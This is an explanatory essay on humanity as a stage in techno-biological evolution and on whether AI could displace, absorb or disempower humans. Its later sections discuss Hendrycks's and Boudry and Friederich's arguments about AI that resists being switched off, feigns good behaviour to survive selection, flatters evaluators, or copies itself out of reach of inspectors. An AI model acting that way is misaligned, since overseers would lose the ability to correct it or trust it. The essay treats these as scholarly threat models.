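# Humanity as a phase in techno-biological evolution, and whether coexistence with AI threatens it

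## What does it mean to call humanity a phase in a larger evolution?

To call humanity a phase in techno-biological evolution is to say that living things and the technology they make belong to one process of change, with humans as a middle stage. Biology produced humans, humans produced machines, and machines may continue the process. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of this idea in 1863, and scientists, engineers and philosophers have offered many since. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given the idea practical importance, because machines now do much work that only people could do before, which raises the question of whether people can survive alongside them.

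People who call humanity a phase in a larger evolution usually mix three claims. The first is a description of biology and technology as a single changing whole, the techno-biological system. The second is a prediction that the human stage of that system will end. The third is a judgement that its ending would be acceptable, or even good.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the other two. Suppose a doctor thinks that people and their devices have always evolved together, expects both to exist a million years from now, and would hate for humanity to end. An engineer thinks a pacemaker is just a tool and that joint evolution is nonsense, but expects a man-made plague to wipe out humanity within a few centuries, and dreads it. A philosopher has no view on evolution and expects humans to last, but thinks that if wiser beings replaced them, nothing of value would be lost.

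The description of humanity as part of a larger evolution is, by itself, close to ordinary biology. Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, lists tools, built environments and language among the things that humans produce and that then affect how humans survive and reproduce. The prediction that humanity will end is less clear. If it means only that humans will die out eventually, it is almost certainly true, since species do. It is interesting only if it means that humans will end because the evolutionary process moves on to machines.

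The word "phase" also suggests more than the description supports. A caterpillar is a phase because its developmental program leads to a moth, but evolution has no such program. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, stresses that local, short-term advantage drives evolutionary change, without foresight or a tendency towards progress. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, although some clearly have. Anyone who moves from the description to the prediction therefore needs to identify a mechanism by which machines would displace people. Moving on to the judgement requires an argument about value, because selection can produce bad outcomes, such as the growth of a tumour, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*,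 classed as natural selection among cells.

### Natural selection and what it acts on

Whether machines could displace people by evolving depends partly on what natural selection needs in order to work. Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- **Variation.** The members of a population differ from one another.
- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
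- **Differential reproduction.** Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

A set of things is a Darwinian population if it meets all three conditions and the inherited differences affect how many offspring each one leaves. The conditions do not require genes, and Lewontin explicitly allowed for cultural inheritance. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still become more common. Godfrey-Smith points out that new variation does not have to be random either, and may lean towards useful traits from the start.

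Even bare molecules can evolve, as strands of RNA did in test-tube experiments that Lewontin described. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues gave the strands a copying enzyme and raw materials. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute.

The simplest mathematical model of selection, the replicator dynamics, shows how much such a gap matters. Let a fraction *p* of a population be of type A and the rest of type B, and let each A leave on average W_A copies and each B leave W_B. The fraction of A in the next round is then

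p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B).

In 4.1 minutes, one original RNA strand becomes two, while one mutant becomes slightly more than four. A mutant that starts at 1% of the mixture therefore makes up about 2% after 4.1 minutes and, if the rates hold, half after about 26 minutes.

This model assumes perfect copying. When copying is noisy, a population can meet all three conditions and still not change. In Godfrey-Smith's example, tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, and the two effects can cancel.

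The entity whose differential reproduction selection acts on is the unit of selection, and there may be several at once. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses the honeybee colony to explain this. Colonies differ from one another. They produce daughter colonies, and because a single queen is the source of each colony's bees, daughters resemble the colony they came from. The hive therefore meets Lewontin's conditions as a hive. But the bees inside it also vary and inherit, as do the cells inside the bees, so the units sit within one another like Russian dolls. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder has no offspring to show for it, yet a hive with such workers may send out more swarms than a hive without them. (Biologists can also do this accounting through the genes that the worker shares with the relatives she protects.)

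A trait that helps reproduction at one level may harm it at another. A cell that ignores the signal to stop dividing outbreeds its neighbours, and the resulting cancer can kill the body they all depend on.

Human societies are probably not units of selection, although they resemble hives in their specialised jobs and shared defences. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that societies mostly persist, grow and spread, and only rarely produce daughter societies. Growth is a poor substitute for reproduction because complex adaptations build up when many offspring vary and the better ones leave more offspring.

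The same reasoning applies with more force to the techno-biological system as a whole. There is only one such system and it has no offspring, so it cannot be a unit of selection. If there is a "larger evolution", it consists of changes among the populations inside the system, and technology may or may not be one of those populations. Rainey shows in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that biology has precedents for both outcomes. Most of what a lineage produces, from duplicated genes to human language, stays tied to that lineage, but a few products become independent of it. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, for example, began as one animal's cells and now pass from animal to animal as a Darwinian population that harms its hosts.

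### The major transitions

Each level in the nest of dolls had an origin. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, treated these origins as a family of events with common features. The standard list runs as follows:

- separate genes joined into chromosomes;
- two kinds of free-living microbe merged into the complex cell, the kind that animals, plants and fungi have;
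- single cells formed multicellular bodies;
- solitary animals formed colonies, such as those of honeybees and termites.

In each of these cases, things that had reproduced on their own became parts of a new whole that reproduces as one. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two tests for it. The parts must no longer be able to reproduce except within the whole, and there must be so little conflict among them that the whole can be considered a single organism. A honeybee colony meets both tests. The members of a *Melipona* bee colony also depend on one another, but too much conflict remains among them for the colony to qualify.

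The list has changed over time. The 1995 book also included the origin of life, sexual reproduction and human language. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) dropped sex as a separate entry and added the origin of plastids, the structures inside plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. He kept language as the last item.

Language is counted as a major transition because the term can mean a new system of inheritance as well as a new level of individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) compares these two meanings. Language has a strong claim as a system of inheritance, since it lets people teach each other a practically unlimited range of information, and skills can accumulate over generations without genetic change. It also lets people who are not kin negotiate who does what, which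 Szathmáry regards as unprecedented.

Researchers disagree about whether people with language also make up a new individual. Szathmáry concedes that human groups are not a transition of the kind that produced bodies and beehives, but argues that they are one in a looser sense. West and colleagues leave language off their list and mark humans as failing both tests. Carmel and colleagues, introducing a journal issue on the question, call the field "still largely speculative" and closed the issue with a sceptic's contribution. The sceptics have the better case on individuality, since people do reproduce outside any particular society, and conflict within societies is considerable. The case for language as a new channel of inheritance does not depend on that dispute, and it matters more for the idea of humanity as a phase, because technical knowledge is also passed on through language.

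The list gives little support to the idea, which people sometimes take from it, that machines are the next step. Szathmáry names signs that a population is heading toward a transition: independent units join, they gain from each other's functions, and something about inheritance is new. But he thinks it is impossible to tell in advance whether the result will be a major transition or a minor one. The parts also don't die out when a transition happens. Mitochondria, for example, descend from one of the microbes that merged into the complex cell. They are still present in human cells and keep remnants of their own DNA, though they can no longer live anywhere else.

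### Four ways for humanity to disappear

The case of the mitochondria shows that "disappear" is too vague. Its opposite here is coexistence, meaning that humans persist over the long run beside AI as a distinct kind that still directs its own affairs. Coexistence can fail in four ways, and the reassurance that "AI need not make humans disappear" means something different for each.

| Kind of disappearance | What has happened | What the reassurance then claims |
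|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain alive | Some humans will go on living, in whatever condition |
| Transformation | Technology has altered human descendants so much that they may no longer count as human | Recognisably human people will continue, even if others alter themselves |
| Absorption | Humans survive as dependent parts of a larger human–AI individual | Humans will keep the ability to live and reproduce apart from AI |
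| Disempowerment | Humans survive but no longer steer the economy, the state or culture | Humans will go on making the decisions that shape their societies |

If the reassurance means only that humanity won't go extinct, it promises very little, since a few thousand people surviving on a reserve would make it true. Writers also use "extinction" in different ways. An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, from final extinction, in which the species dies out and leaves no successors. If AI outlived the last human and counts as a successor, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Someone who worries only about final extinction could therefore call humanity safe while expecting every human being to die. In the table, extinction means that no humans are left, whether or not they have successors. Succession means that AI takes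 over humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence, and successionism is the view that this would be good or that people should bring it about.

Humanity could be transformed without anyone being killed, as generations of parents choose implants or edited genes for their children. Whether humanity would then have disappeared depends on how one defines "human", which no experiment on AI systems will settle. The Salon essay's term "normative extinction" refers to a related worry, that humanity's successors might lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have.

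Absorption may leave human bodies as they are, but it changes the unit of selection. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports on a proposal in which growing interdependence ends with selection acting on humans and AI together. The two tests that West and colleagues set for past transitions would apply here too, so it matters whether people can still raise children without AI.

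People could be disempowered while remaining numerous, healthy, biologically unchanged and able to reproduce without help. For example, they could live on generous allowances in a country where machines run the firms, draft the laws and make most of the films.

A safeguard against one of the four may do nothing about another, or may make it more likely. If AI systems needed people to maintain their power supply and people needed AI systems to grow their food, each would have a reason to keep the other going, which would lower the risk of extinction. But if that dependence grew until neither could reproduce without the other, it would meet the first test for absorption. A law that reserved every public office for humans would guard against one form of disempowerment, but people would be as free as before to alter their children.

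## Where did the idea come from, and what forms does it take?

Writers who treat humanity as a phase have predicted all four of these fates for it, sometimes more than one in the same book. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea to two things that came together in Victorian England. Factories had begun to use machines to make machines, which the novelist and politician Benjamin Disraeli called a mystery in 1844, and in 1859 Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species*. Within a few years people were writing about machines that reproduce and evolve. (Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so there may be earlier versions in other languages.)

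These writers disagree most about what will happen to humans. Some expect machines to succeed humans, some expect humans to merge with machines, and some expect both to continue in one mixed system.

### Machines succeed humans

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, wrote a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he observed that machinery had advanced rapidly from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while plants and animals had barely changed. He wrote that usefulness to people plays the same role among machines as natural selection does among living things. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected that power to become for machines what intellect is for humans, which would make humans the inferior race.

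In Butler's letter, humans survive as the machines' equivalent of horses and dogs, and the machines treat them well because they need humans to feed, repair and breed them. Machines succeed humans as the dominant power without wiping them out, but humans are safe only while the machines depend on them. Butler wavers on how long that will be. He writes that breeding machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he says that machines may one day develop reproductive organs, since people want them to. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke (he also claims that meat-eating has made farm animals happier on the whole), and it is hard to tell how much of it he believed.

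Butler reworked the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a fictional scholar answers two objections to it. One is that machines have no consciousness. The scholar replies that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have thought consciousness impossible. He adds that if behaviour that looks mechanical, such as a flower closing on a fly, involves some consciousness, advanced machines may have the beginnings of it too. If instead humans descend from things that had none, he says, the descendants of machines could acquire it as humans did.

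The other objection is that machines can't reproduce. As Taylor and Dorin explain, Butler answers that they reproduce as a group. Machines make nearly all other machines, and people help them reproduce, as bees do for flowers by carrying pollen. Nobody has to intend the outcome, because owners find it profitable to spend money and labour to make machines "breed better and better". The scholar concludes that machines live as parasites on human greed. He also fears that machines will make people more equal in strength, so that selection on the human body weakens and the body wastes away.

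The market mechanism is the strongest part of the argument because it explains how machines with no plans of their own could improve while leaving humans worse off. The parasite comparison is weaker, because a parasite usually reduces the number of offspring its host has, and the population of England and Wales more than doubled between 1801 and 1871, as steam power spread.

The economist Alfred Marshall came closer to Darwin in a talk he gave at Cambridge in about 1867. He imagined a machine with a brain made of wheels. Whenever two wheels moved together, the band connecting them would tighten, so the machine would learn by association. Such a machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and those that suited their surroundings would find fuel more easily and stay active longer. Marshall concluded that natural selection would then be in full operation. His account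 nearly meets Lewontin's conditions, but he says only that the better machines last longer, not that they leave more copies. The talk had no influence on the debate because it wasn't published until 1994.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea of succession its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that for most of the history of life, genes carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next. Humans now also pass on a great deal through speech, books and machines. This culture still depends on human bodies, but robots that could build and improve themselves would end that dependence, and a faster form of inheritance would displace DNA. As a precedent, Moravec cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's proposal that the first living things were clay crystals, and that organic molecules which at first aided the crystals later replaced them. The precedent is weak because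 nobody has shown that life began in clay.

Moravec also estimated when computers would be powerful enough to imitate a human brain. In his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he put the requirement at about 100 trillion instructions per second, a million times more than a 1999 personal computer could manage. At the pace of progress then, closing the gap would take another two or three decades, though he called this extrapolation risky. Even if it is right about when machines might think as well as people, it doesn't explain why they would displace us.

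Other writers reach the idea of succession through astronomy. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003) that a society able to improve intelligence will do so. Civilisations on other planets could be millions of years older than ours, so he thought most had probably stopped being biological long ago. The astronomer Martin Rees argues similarly from timescales. The earth is about 4.5 billion years old, technological civilisation is a few thousand, and billions of years lie ahead. If machines take over within a few centuries and then last, biological intelligence will have been a brief stage between the first life and a much longer era of machines.

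The arithmetic is correct, but the takeover is one of the argument's premises. The argument also leaves open whether humans would die out. Bacteria had the earth to themselves for a very long time, and they still live alongside the forms of life that came later.

Elon Musk put the fear of succession into computing terms in 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. The comparison assumes that machines won't need people once they are running, which is the very point on which Butler wavered. (A real boot loader stays on the disk, because the computer needs it again at the next start.)

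### Humans merge with machines

Butler was also the first to criticize his own letter. In *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, he argues that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, and that it is a mistake to treat them as animals and expect them to triumph. The first was a stick that some ape learned to carry, which Butler thought had helped to make the ape walk upright. Later limbs include the umbrella, the pocket-book that holds a person's memory, and the railway train, which he describes as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He says bees have hardly advanced because they never learned to add to their bodies.

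These limbs also change their owners. People who grow up among ploughs, ships and printing presses turn out differently from people who don't. Taylor and Dorin see this idea as an early version of niche construction, the biologists' term for organisms altering the environment that then shapes them. Because the rich can attach more limbs than the poor, Butler thinks the two differ more in their physical organisation than any two races do. He continued to use both views of machines. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he explained that the limb view had also gone into the novel and had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit*.

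One way to choose between Butler's two views of machines is to ask how machines get copied. An arm grows and dies with its owner, but a locomotive can outlast its driver, and the factory will go on building locomotives whether or not the driver has children. The factory still needs workers, though, so the locomotive hasn't become independent in the way that the Tasmanian devils' tumours have.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal took the merger much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). According to Taylor and Dorin, he argued that people who wanted more energy would have to leave the earth, which catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's output. They would live in hollow spheres about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants, and replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. Bernal called "normal man" an evolutionary dead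 end and "mechanical man" the true continuation of evolution. He expected artificial life to serve people, who would let it evolve freely only in experiments.

Bernal's spheres matter more to the evolutionary question than his artificial organs do. The spheres build new spheres, come to differ in construction and in their colonists' habits, and compete for sunlight and asteroid rock. If new spheres resemble the ones that built them, they form a Darwinian population of habitats. The people inside would be parts of the habitats that selection acts on, and if they could no longer live or raise children anywhere else, they would be close to being absorbed into them. Bernal also suggested that humanity might split in two, with one branch mechanising itself and the other choosing a simpler life close to nature. Humanity would then survive as a distinct kind, provided that the mechanised branch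 left the other alone.

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, argues for the merger on practical grounds, starting with old age. Natural selection only weakly favours genes that keep adults alive long after they have raised their young, and centuries of better medicine have not raised the maximum human lifespan much beyond 115 years. Surgeons already replace worn-out organs, and he expects them to learn to replace the rest. The brain is harder, because a person who swapped it for another would lose the knowledge that makes them who they are. He therefore proposes that people first attach accessories to the brain, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes, and later replace its parts with artificial ones. Each new part would need to have the same important effects on the other parts, but wouldn't have to copy the original in every detail.

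He also thinks that people would gain a lot from this. In the experiments he cites, people learned and later remembered no more than about two bits per second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. An artificial brain could store more and think a million times faster, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year. People who made all these changes would have become machines, so he sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace "us". He prefers to call them our "mind-children", a term he takes from Moravec.

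But a child is a different person from its parent. Replacing your brain bit by bit might preserve you, if Minsky is right about which details matter, but designing a new mind that runs a million times faster would not. He moves from one to the other as if the first justified the second. Whether his future counts as transformation or succession depends on which of the two happens.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored. It is stored in the structure of atoms in the first epoch, in DNA in the second, in brains in the third and in the designs of technology in the fourth. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology, and in the sixth, the combined intelligence spreads through the universe. Kurzweil argues that change keeps speeding up because each epoch builds on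 the products of the one before.

But he chose the milestones knowing the outcome. Any list of the events that led to humans and computers will tend to cluster near the present, partly because recent history is better known and easier to divide into small steps. Even a real acceleration wouldn't show that the next step is a merger, since Moravec could use the same curve to argue for succession.

The physicist Max Tegmark leaves that choice open. In *Life 3.0* (2017) he sorts living things by whether they can redesign their "hardware" (the body) and their "software" (the knowledge and skills they use to process information and decide what to do).

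- **Life 1.0**, such as a bacterium, gets both its hardware and its software from evolution and can redesign neither.
- **Life 2.0**, meaning humans, can redesign much of its software, for example by learning a language or a trade, but is largely stuck with the body that evolution gave it.
- **Life 3.0**, which does not exist yet, could redesign both.

A person with a fully artificial body and brain would count as Life 3.0, and so would a robot that had never been a person. Tegmark says that pacemakers and artificial knees may already make humans Life 2.1. His numbers only rank abilities, although they look like a sequence of replacements.

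### Both continue in one mixed system

Fewer writers have imagined humans and machines coexisting. Taylor and Dorin found that none of the early authors who described a friendly alliance was fully convinced by it. For example, in *The Last Evolution* (1932), a story by the American science-fiction writer John W. Campbell, humans supply creativity, machines supply logic, and the two live in peace until aliens invade. The machines design a better machine, which leads to still better ones, and the last of these defeats the invaders, but by then every human is dead. Before they die, the last two people console themselves that the machines are the children of men.

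The humans in the story die because they are easier to kill than the machines. Neither side betrays the other, but their good relations don't save the humans. In another Campbell story, *The Machine* (1935), the danger is comfort. A machine meets all the needs of a human-like people, who grow helpless and worship it. It then leaves their planet so that they can learn to look after themselves.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, offers a non-fiction version in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He uses the word "technium" for all technology and the laws, art and institutions that go with it, which he treats as one system that feeds its own growth. Kelly calls it a seventh kingdom of life and believes it extends trends he sees in biology towards more complexity, diversity and specialisation. In his account, humans remain part of the system as both its parents and its offspring.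 His optimism depends on those trends being real tendencies of evolution, which Godfrey-Smith, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith all give reason to doubt. Selection also can't produce the trends by acting on the technium as a whole, for the same reason that it can't act on the whole techno-biological system. In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock also keeps living things in the system, arguing that machines would need them to keep the planet cool.

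Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, make the fullest case that the human stage can end without humans dying out. They describe society as a network of agents, most of them people now, that may come to include cyborgs, self-driving cars and organisations that are part human and part machine. In their account, intelligence in this network has been moving beyond the limits of biology since the first toolmakers, some 2.5 million years ago. They call the coming stage post-biological because non-biological agents will matter more and technology will shape living bodies more than natural evolution does. Both changes can happen without biological structures disappearing.

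The process is a loop between understanding the world and changing it. Farming required only a basic knowledge of plants and animals, but it allowed people to settle, and settlements needed storage, weather forecasts and ways to get rid of waste. Solving those problems let people build larger settlements, which brought new problems.

Veitas and Weinbaum think the loop now runs faster than people can follow, which makes society fragile. A local outbreak of disease can spread around the world by plane. Traders who expect a share price to fall will sell, and so make it fall. Statistics fail too, because a sample of a thousand people gives a good estimate of average height but a very poor one of the richest person's wealth. Engineers make matters worse by building systems that, like clockwork, need every part to work. A brain loses thousands of neurons a day with little effect, while one faulty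 bit can disable a large computer. Veitas and Weinbaum see three possible paths from here: collapse, a forcible attempt to bring progress under control, or a future of abundance.

Their route to abundance relies on "antifragility", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for gaining from shocks. They argue that life as a whole has this property because evolution amounts to a huge number of experiments. Most species fail with little harm to the rest, while the few successes spread and become the starting point for more experiments. Society, they say, should work the same way. Communities would hold many different worldviews, made up of separable parts that others could copy, so that failures stayed local and good ideas spread. Shifting coalitions would take over the work of nation states. The model is open-source software, such as the Apache web server, which eight programmers started in 1995 and which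 ran about half of the world's web servers by 2013.

Once abundance means that nobody has to compete for food, energy or safety, selection can favour what people like over what helps them survive. This has already happened with clothes, which began as protection from the weather and became a way for people to show who they are. Veitas and Weinbaum expect people to edit their memories, alter their personalities or join their minds together, and they expect kinds of intelligence to multiply. People who wanted no part in this could live alongside the others without cooperating. Diversity makes society antifragile, which leads to abundance, which in turn produces more diversity.

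One problem with this is that the circle has to start somewhere, and they admit that nothing guarantees abundance. Another is that abundance wouldn't stop selection. Agents that copied themselves faster would still become more common, like the bacteria in surplus broth. If the copies multiplied fast enough, they would also use up the abundance.

The comparison with life is the worst problem. Life gains from shocks because species are expendable, and Veitas and Weinbaum point out that far more species have died out than are alive today. If humanity is one of the experiments, the health of the whole system does not protect it. They come close to accepting this, since they treat worldviews as the units that evolve, and promise that intelligence will keep expanding but not that every individual will be safe. Their argument supports the claim that a post-biological stage need not involve human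 extinction, but it gives much less reason to expect that humans will still direct their own affairs.

### What evidence each form would need

Even if machines beat people at most tasks, the case for succession would depend on two further claims. The first is that machines can sustain themselves without people, which means running the mines, power stations and chip factories as well as writing the software. The second is that such machines would take the land, energy or authority that humans rely on. A fall in the human labour needed to build the next generation of machines would be evidence for the first claim. Signs of an old machine civilisation around another star would strongly support the cosmic version of the idea, but astronomers have found none.

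People who merge with machines would have to keep up with machines that have no human parts. If a brain with implants is always slower than a computer alone, merging only delays succession. People would also have to keep control of their implants. Experiments could settle both points, but not whether someone whose brain has been replaced piece by piece is still the same person, or still human, because that depends on what those words mean.

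A mixed system is the hardest to support, because its defenders have to show that it will last. They need a mechanism that would restore the human share of resources and decisions if it began to shrink, and evidence that the mechanism would still work when machines are much more capable than people. People have lived with machines for a very long time without being displaced, but this is limited evidence because the machines have always depended on people.

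## Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Crops and farm animals evolve even though they depend on people, so AI could also evolve without becoming self-sufficient. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, at least loosely. The dispute is about who does the selecting, and therefore which traits will spread.

The things that might be evolving are models, prompts and agents. A model is a large file of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. A prompt is a written instruction that a person or program gives to a model. An agent is a model combined with instructions, memory and software tools that let it carry out tasks such as fixing a computer program.

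### Variation, copying and selection in AI

Variation among AI systems is easy to find. Firms sell models with different abilities, customers adapt them, and two agents running on the same model can behave differently because their prompts differ. Engineers produce most of this variation by trying to improve something, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once, which biological evolution rarely does.

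AI systems meet the condition of heredity less clearly. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so new variation has to come from retraining or editing. When a firm trains a new model from scratch, it may reuse only the data, design and methods of earlier ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts this as heredity because later systems still resemble earlier ones. But developers may borrow from several rival models at once, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that natural selection has less effect when lines of descent become tangled. The loss need not be large, since bacteria often pass genes to unrelated neighbours, and antibiotic resistance spreads partly in this way.

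It is also unclear what counts as having more offspring. Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, measures the success of any piece of information, from a virus genome to Hamlet's soliloquy, by the number of physical objects that store it. By that measure, a free model on a hundred thousand home computers beats a commercial model that runs in a few data centres and answers far more questions. The commercial model's owner would disagree. (Rainey doubts that current AI systems have offspring at all, since they mostly persist without descent.)

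People usually decide which systems spread by choosing what to release, buy or copy, but some selection now depends on automated tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, takes an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and runs the new version on programming tests. Agents that score well are more likely to become parents of further versions. This process meets all three conditions, but as Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, humans chose the tests.

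In Tierra, an artificial-life simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no one sets a test to decide which survive. Over many generations, parasites appeared, followed by parasites of those parasites. Natural selection can therefore occur in software, although Tierra's programs can't leave the simulation and are far simpler than AI agents.

Sometimes only the agents' work evolves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that some 10,000 agents had taken about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. The attempts at a proof varied, and later ones descended from earlier ones, but the agents themselves need not have changed.

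### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection will shape AI and that the results will be bad for people. After his paper first appeared, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". The argument has five steps:

1. There will be many different AI systems, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others, so natural selection applies to them.
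2. Competition among firms and among states will largely determine which systems spread.
3. To keep up with their rivals, people will hand more decisions to AI and check fewer of them.
4. Under these conditions, selfish systems will spread best.
5. Selfish systems that are more intelligent than people could take control of the future.

The third step can happen without anyone wanting to give up control. Suppose a firm's AI writes successful advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. To save time, the firm starts asking for just "a new campaign" and leaves the details to the AI. Later it gives the AI a bank account, and then the power to hire and fire. Each change saves money, and any firm that refuses to make it falls behind.

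Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that the chess computer Deep Blue followed in 1997. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself to play better, in ways that are much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned and discovered only after release. This history is good evidence that developers choose performance over transparency when they can't have both, but it doesn't show that AI systems are selfish, because a system can be hard to understand without working against anyone.

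The argument that natural selection would make AI systems selfish rests mostly on examples. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it will tend to make more money for its owner. People will also more often switch off an agent that is easy to remove than one that is built into a company's daily work. An agent can have these advantages without wanting to survive. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not intent, as when male lions kill cubs that other males fathered. Natural selection also produces altruism, mainly towards relatives and those who return favours, but he doubts that either kind would protect people from AI systems more capable than they are.

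Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" very broadly, though. He calls it selfish when an AI automates a task and leaves someone without a job, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, applies the term to any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. By this standard, a spreadsheet that replaced a clerk would nearly count as selfish. The fourth step is easy to accept in this broad sense, but the fifth requires a narrower one, in which systems resist correction or take resources against people's wishes. His examples show how such systems might gain an advantage, but not that the advantage would outweigh the other factors that affect which systems people keep.

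### Domesticated and unsupervised selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" both in a broad sense that includes the breeding of spaniels and in a narrow sense limited to blind selection, where no intelligent being chooses who reproduces. Blind selection usually produces selfishness, but breeders can select for the opposite. People have long killed dogs that attacked humans, or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result.

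Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated by that standard. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself with slight changes. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI for its ability to kill, much as some people breed fighting dogs. By contrast, Boudry and Friederich use "going feral" for a scenario in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power, and they agree with Hendrycks that the outcome could be a grave danger.

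A simple calculation can show how much difference control over copying makes. Suppose each copy of an ordinary AI system leaves 1.00 copies per round, while each copy of a variant leaves 1.10, and the variant starts at 1% of the population. Inspectors may then remove some share of the variant's copies each round.

| Share of the variant removed each round | Copies left per round | What happens to the variant |
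|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | Passes half of the population after 49 rounds |
| 5% | 1.045 | Passes half after 105 rounds |
| About 9.1% | 1.00 | Stays at 1% |
| 15% | 0.935 | Falls below 0.1% after 35 rounds |

The variant's own advantage is the same in every row. Whoever controls copying can still make it decline by removing more than about one in eleven of its copies each round. But this works only if they can tell the variant from the ordinary kind and reach the machines it runs on. Once the copies are out of reach, the first row applies. Inspection that only slows the variant, as in the second row, delays the outcome but doesn't change it.

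Hendrycks could reply that nobody is in charge of a market. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where safety improved alongside competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor and that its designers understand it less well, but note that people bred animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

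Those breeders could find out fairly quickly that a dog bit or a potato made people ill, whereas an AI system may pass every test and fail later. A system that understood how people were selecting it might even behave well in order to survive the selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is close to circular, since a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. This is a fair answer to the case of deliberate deception, but it doesn't cover another of Hendrycks's examples, in which people reward a model for answers they believe to be true. When people are wrong, they reward the model for agreeing with them, so a tendency to flatter can spread without any hidden motive.

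Lo and Zhao show in a mathematical model how selection for the wrong thing can go. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. If action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose *a*, because a lineage that always bets on one action eventually dies out. If a fraction *f* choose *a* instead, the lineage loses an amount of growth per generation (measured in logarithms) equal to

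L = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With *p* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.5, the loss is about 0.08, which means roughly 8% fewer members each generation than the best lineage would have. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of reducing this loss. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and better-adapted lineages spread. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

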